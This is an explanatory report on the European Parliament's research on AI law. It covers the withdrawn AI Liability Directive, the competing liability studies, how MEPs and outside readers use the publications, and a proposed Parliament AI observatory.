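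Hacker's main criticisms in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* were that the Commission's assessment explored too few policy options and compared costs and benefits too briefly, particularly for strict liability. *Tackling AI liability*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, names some of the missing options. The Commission could have considered a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, instead of a directive, which each state must turn into national law. It could also have combined strict liability with a cap on compensation, or required defendants to prove that they were not at fault. The Parliament had asked for versions of all three in 2020, so the Commission almost certainly knew about them.

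Hacker also thought that the directive covered too little. Its strongest help for victims applied only to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. In his view, that classification reflects risks to society and misses some serious risks to individuals. He suggested a broader group of "high-impact" systems, which would include:

- general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT
- autonomous vehicles and other products that the AI Act leaves mainly to older safety laws
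- AI for types of insurance other than life and health insurance, which the AI Act already treats as high-risk

For general-purpose AI, the presumption of causality would apply if the provider had broken certain AI Act duties, such as the duty to evaluate a model or reduce its systemic risks. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* argued that it is difficult in practice to say when a provider has done enough, because the provider cannot foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. It argued that the presumption would work only with a clear code of practice, which was still a first draft in November 2024.

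Hacker was more cautious about strict liability than about scope. Strict liability would simplify compensation and push companies to take the cost of harm into account, but it could also discourage small companies, invite abusive lawsuits and keep useful AI off the market. The study discusses combining strict liability for some systems with fault-based liability for others. In *The Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, McCann FitzGerald read this as support for a two-track law, while MediaLaws complained that the study described the trade-off without resolving it. The study's clearest recommendation is that anyone who uses an AI system banned by the AI Act should pay for the damage, even if they had been careful.

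The most ambitious proposal was to replace the planned AI Liability Directive with a regulation on liability for all software. The revised Product Liability Directive already covers all software, so a separate law for AI would require courts to decide which programs count as AI. A single software law would avoid that question and give victims the same rights across the EU.

MediaLaws, however, pointed out a weakness. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if a court found it "excessively difficult" for the victim to prove the causal link. Courts would judge this from features such as autonomy and opacity, which ordinary software often lacks. Developers of ordinary software also have no obligations under the AI Act, so they would find it harder to show that they had behaved properly. Linklaters expected resistance to both strict liability and a regulation, because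 both would interfere deeply with national law.

### Was the directive still necessary?

The main argument against the AI liability directive was that the revised Product Liability Directive, the other half of the Commission's package, had made it unnecessary. The revised directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, gives victims access to evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link. According to LexBlog, this led many EU countries to question whether they needed a second law. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted the internal market committee's opinion, argued that more legislation would harm business and that the EU should first see the full effect of the product rules, as reported in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

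The argument works fairly well for the woman in the example. Because she was physically injured, she could sue the developer under the revised product rules without proving carelessness, although she would still have to prove that the system was defective. The argument works badly for someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, because the product rules do not compensate for discrimination as such or for purely financial loss. Hacker wanted the AI liability directive to cover these cases, and this is the strongest part of the study's case for a separate law.

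Waiting for evidence also had a drawback, because there would be none for some time. Member states had until December 2026 to put the revised product rules into national law, so in 2025 there were no effects to study.

### How the proposal ended

At a JURI hearing on 30 January 2025, MEPs heard a presentation of the Hacker study. On 11 February, the Commission announced in its work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal. The Commission cited the lack of agreement on a final text and left open a new proposal or a different approach, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. France, Italy and Denmark had repeated their objections at a Council meeting in November 2024, according to press reports cited by MediaLaws.

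MEPs were divided too. IMCO, which was advising JURI, split between left and right at a meeting a week after the announcement. Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports that IMCO adopted Złotowski's opinion by 32 votes to 15 on 20 May. The opinion asked JURI to propose rejecting the directive.

JURI then received another study in favour of legislation. The July 2025 policy department study by Bertolini compared four options:

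1. Withdraw the proposal. Bertolini expected member states to write their own rules, as Germany had already done for automated driving, and companies to face a different regime in each country.
2. Keep it as it was. This was even worse, because it would lead to much the same confusion and make it harder to pass a better law later.
3. Add a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems. This would be a real improvement.
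4. Replace it with strict liability for high-risk systems, preferably in a regulation. This was the best option.

Bertolini opposed the withdrawal but agreed with the critics that the Commission's text was not worth saving. He thought victims would have to prove so much before the presumption applied that it would help them little, and that courts would probably turn to more familiar national rules. He was also sceptical of the product liability rules, because few people had brought cases under the 1985 directive, fewer had won, and the revision had kept some of its main limits, including a defence for risks that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale.

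Bertolini wanted the victim to have a single party to sue, the one that controls the AI system and profits from its use. That party could pass on the cost through insurance, prices or claims against its suppliers. The woman in the example would then not have to work out whether the hospital or the developer had made the mistake. Bertolini had already argued in a 2020 study, also for JURI, that whoever could best manage the risk should be strictly liable.

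Bertolini also found no evidence that product liability had made companies invest more in safety, and attributed such investment more to safety laws and concern for reputation. This weakens the common argument, assumed in the Parliament's 2020 resolution, that liability gives companies a reason to avoid causing harm. The case for strict liability in the 2025 study therefore depends mostly on compensating victims and reducing legal costs. If the finding is right, any estimate based on liability rules making companies more careful also needs caution.

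The Commission confirmed in the summer that it would drop the proposal. According to Euronews (2025), Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, took the Commission to court for failing to release documents about the decision. He noted that the decision had followed a meeting between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US Vice President JD Vance. The withdrawal became official in October.

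The Parliament could still have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal. On 3 December, JURI recommended against this by 20 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes Meeting of 3 December 2025* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that the centre-right firmly opposed a lawsuit, while progressive MEPs gave up on one to avoid damaging their position in another case, so the vote does not show that nearly all members were content with the withdrawal.

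MEPs discussed liability again on 22 October 2026, in a plenary debate on global AI rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability legislation, and that Arba Kokalari, who had co-led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) reported that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" for the withdrawal and said that the AI Act and the revised product rules already covered some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, had answered that point in an earlier interview, saying that fines under the Act can punish a company but don't compensate the person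 it harmed.

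## How MEPs and outside readers use the publications, and how far to rely on them

The liability studies reached MEPs through a committee, one of several routes. Some of the others leave no public record, so it is hard to say how much the research matters.

### How the research reaches MEPs

MEPs and their assistants can request information or analysis on any EU policy through the Members' Hotline, a single point of contact for all EPRS services. An analyst may write a reply for that office alone. For example, an MEP might ask how dropping the registration duty for some AI systems would affect hospitals in her country. She might use the answer in an amendment or a speech, or not use it at all. If the answer stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether or how she used it.

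Plenary notes follow the Parliament's calendar. The round-up that EPRS published on 27 November 2026 follows up only on "key dossiers identified by EPRS" and refers readers to the plenary minutes for more detail. Its annex has a table showing how each political group voted on the laws that MEPs decided that week. Tables like this are useful after a split vote, such as the one on the Digital Omnibus on AI in June.

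As well as providing committees with studies, the European Parliament runs workshops where MEPs can question experts and sets up expert panels that regularly supply written contributions. The policy departments also write background notes and speaking points for the Parliament's political authorities. Speaking points bring the research closest to politics, because a politician may use a researcher's words without the audience knowing where they came from.

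Some committee requests concern AI as a tool for the EU's own work. The legal affairs committee, JURI, requested *Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring the Application of EU Law* (2025), which examines how AI could help check whether EU law is working in practice.

The figures, such as the nearly 1,000 publications EPRS writes a year, measure output more than use. EPRS also reports on its work for committees, most recently in *European Parliament work in the fields of impact assessment and evaluation* (2026), which covers 2025. An earlier report breaks down publications from 2019 to 2024 by type and requesting committee, and has a section on what became of the research. But these reports are unlikely to show how often individual MEPs call the hotline. Independent research on which MEPs use the service, and for what, seems scarce.

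### Readers outside the Parliament

EPRS also wants outside readers. It says it offers think tanks and researchers a monthly newsletter linking to a selection of its publications.

Law firms use the studies as advance notice of what might change for their clients. Linklaters and McCann FitzGerald, for example, both summarized Philipp Hacker's 2024 study on AI liability. Such summaries can go out of date as quickly as the studies themselves. Less than five months after Hacker's study came out, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the AI liability proposal the study assessed.

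Other websites repost whole documents, as the Italian site Astrid does with the JURI analysis on monitoring EU law. These copies normally aren't updated after they are uploaded, so they are useful for finding old editions but risky as guides to current law. Independent policy trackers such as Digital Policy Alert record many of the same steps as the Parliament's Legislative Train, so they are a good cross-check when a Train entry looks wrong.

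Academics cite the briefings as background. *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), an article from Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai, lists 24 references on the omnibus. Three of them are to EPRS material: the March briefing, the February blog post about the same briefing, and the Legislative Train entry. The first two are versions of one document, so the three references amount to two separate sources.

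The article relies on EPRS for one of its main points, that the omnibus makes targeted changes and leaves the AI Act's basic approach alone. It credits this to EPRS's "background materials" and later repeats it as EPRS's own characterisation of the file. The description is close to the Commission's argument that the changes were technical, so the article probably gives it more independent authority than it deserves. It helps to check whether a briefing's summary of a proposal is EPRS's own assessment or a restatement of the Commission's.

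Journalists can also leave out a study's author. In September 2024, Stieffatre covered Hacker's study for the news agency Agence Europe in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The headline ended with "according to European Parliament", and the article attributes the recommendations to EPRS without mentioning Hacker. A reader who saw only the headline would have taken one legal scholar's advice for the position of the whole Parliament.

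The Parliament had no position on the directive yet. Stieffatre wrote that the committees had yet to examine it and that JURI was due to resume work by the end of October. The mistake is understandable, because the Parliament had asked for strict liability in 2020 and the study referred to that resolution. But the headline was a poor guide to what MEPs would do next, as the internal market committee opposed the directive eight months later. It also overstated Hacker's certainty about strict liability.

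### Does EPRS research shape AI law?

For research to influence legislation, somebody has to want it, MEPs or their staff have to read it, and a legal text has to change because of it. People often offer citations as proof that all three happened, but citations are the weakest evidence of this, though the easiest to check.

The covers of studies on AI name the committees that requested them, which is good evidence that committees commission research on the subject. A request also means that the political groups' coordinators agreed to it. But a committee may already have a view when it requests a study. For example, the Parliament had favoured strict liability for four years when Hacker delivered his study. No committee requested the briefings on the AI Act and the omnibus, because EPRS writes such briefings on its own initiative.

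There is much less evidence that people read the publications. MEPs at the JURI hearing in January 2025 heard a presentation of Hacker's study, so they at least knew its main points. EPRS has visitor statistics for the briefings on its blog, but it says these cover only page visits, visitors' countries and clicks. A visit from Belgium could come from an MEP's assistant, a lobbyist or a student. An assistant who opened the same briefing on the Think Tank portal would not appear in the blog's figures.

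The 2020 resolution on liability cites an EPRS study, but the rapporteur had drafted his rules before the study came out. MEPs may cite a study because it supports what they already want. They may also take an idea from a briefing or a confidential answer and never mention the source. Counting citations would overstate the influence of EPRS in the first case and miss it in the second.

To show that research changed a text, one would have to find a provision that was missing from the draft but appeared in the study and then in an amendment. One would also have to rule out other sources, which is harder. For example, Niestadt's briefing discussed fixed dates for the high-risk rules and the committees chose them, but the Council and the industry group CCIA Europe had already supported them.

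The Fudan University article has this problem when it discusses the EU's data protection authorities. It cites a "high degree of alignment" between their January 2026 opinion and the later positions of the Council and the Parliament, and infers that the authorities substantially limited how far the changes could go. They may well have, but consumer groups and doctors had asked for several of the same things, and agreement alone can't show whose arguments persuaded the negotiators.

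The Parliament's researchers made their clearest recommendations on AI liability. The studies of 2020, 2024 and 2025 all supported new EU rules, but the EU has not adopted any. The research may still have helped supporters of the proposed directive make their case or kept it under consideration for longer. The Parliament's research informs the debate on AI law and gives MEPs arguments to use, but the public record doesn't show that it shapes the law.

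### Does impartial mean reliable?

EPRS aims to be independent and objective, and its briefings on AI report opposing views, but its publications can still contain mistakes or go out of date. Tambiama Madiega's briefing on the AI Act presented the views of both industry and its critics but misdescribed the threshold for powerful models. The AI Act timeline note was out of date in June 2026.

A balanced survey of opinion that gives each organisation a sentence or two is useful for finding out who objected to a proposal, but much less useful for deciding who was right.

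EPRS's independence is harder to judge, because it is part of the Parliament it serves. According to its mission statement, its work contributes "to the Parliament’s effectiveness and influence". Its analysts can be neutral between political groups and still share the Parliament's interest in a strong negotiating position against the Commission. The risk of bias is probably greatest in the added value assessments, because the Parliament pays for them and benefits from a large estimate.

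The evidence is mixed on whether EPRS publishes only what suits the Parliament. The unfavourable scenarios in the 2019 study on robotics and AI are strong evidence that it doesn't, although the abstract left them out. Using an outside author doesn't fully solve the problem, because the Parliament still chooses the author and the question.

EPRS names its authors, makes them responsible for the content in a standard disclaimer, and has an editorial unit that sets standards for everything it publishes. Committees can also ask it to assess the impact of their own major amendments, which usefully balances its scrutiny of the Commission. These safeguards make the work more careful, but they can't catch every error. An editor without technical knowledge could easily have missed the error in Madiega's briefing.

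Published criticism of the service as a whole seems to be rare. Critics usually argue with a particular study, as MediaLaws did with Hacker's.

### Checking and citing a document

Most of the mistakes described here are easy to avoid. Before relying on a document:

1. Look at the type. The first page or cover says whether it is a briefing, an At a Glance note, a study or an in-depth analysis.
2. Find the author, and see who issued the document and who requested it. The cover of the analysis on monitoring EU law names JURI and a policy department, so it would be wrong to call it an EPRS paper.
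3. Note the month. On the newer web pages, this is the "last updated" date.
4. Check for a later edition, and save a copy of the one you use.
5. Open the procedure file in the Legislative Observatory to see what has happened since that month.
6. Read the legal text itself for any deadline, threshold or duty. If the law has changed since it was adopted, use the amended version.

A complete citation could read: Maria Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, EPRS briefing, PE 782.651, March 2026. In running text, a writer can say "Hacker recommends, in a study for the European Parliament", but "the Parliament recommends" is accurate only for something the plenary has adopted.

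Page numbers may become less useful in citations. *Enhanced service delivery through 'digitally native' research publications in the European Parliament* (Bassot and Vuijlsteke, 2025) described an EPRS project to manage the content of publications separately from their layout and produce several formats from one source. A web page has no fixed page numbers, so it is safer to cite a section heading.

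### A proposed AI observatory

On 12 November 2026, MEPs passed a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution, which affects the Parliament's own research on AI, proposes a "European Parliament AI observatory", a small administrative unit that would support the committees.

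The resolution came from the constitutional affairs committee. Its rapporteur, the Greek conservative Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, was due to present his draft to members of national parliaments on 14 April, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026). In the final text, MEPs go well beyond the observatory and call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They accept that AI can support evidence-based policymaking and the evaluation of EU law, but say that it must never replace human political responsibility.

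The observatory's tasks would include evaluating AI laws once they are in force and analysing how AI affects democratic processes and the balance of power between the EU institutions, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). These tasks overlap with existing services, since EPRS has a unit that evaluates laws after adoption and one of the policy departments works for the constitutional affairs committee. Neither EUbusiness nor The Brussels Times mentions EPRS in its account of the proposal.

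The proposal describes the observatory as budget-neutral, so its staff would presumably have to come from existing departments. The Parliament planned EPRS on the same basis in 2013. Putting the observatory inside EPRS would be the simplest arrangement. A separate unit could develop more expertise on AI, but it would give readers another publisher to tell apart from EPRS and the policy departments.

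The unit would have only part of the AI Act to evaluate at first. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models since August 2025, but the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't itself create the unit. The Parliament's Bureau would probably decide whether to do that, as it did for the directorate for impact assessment.
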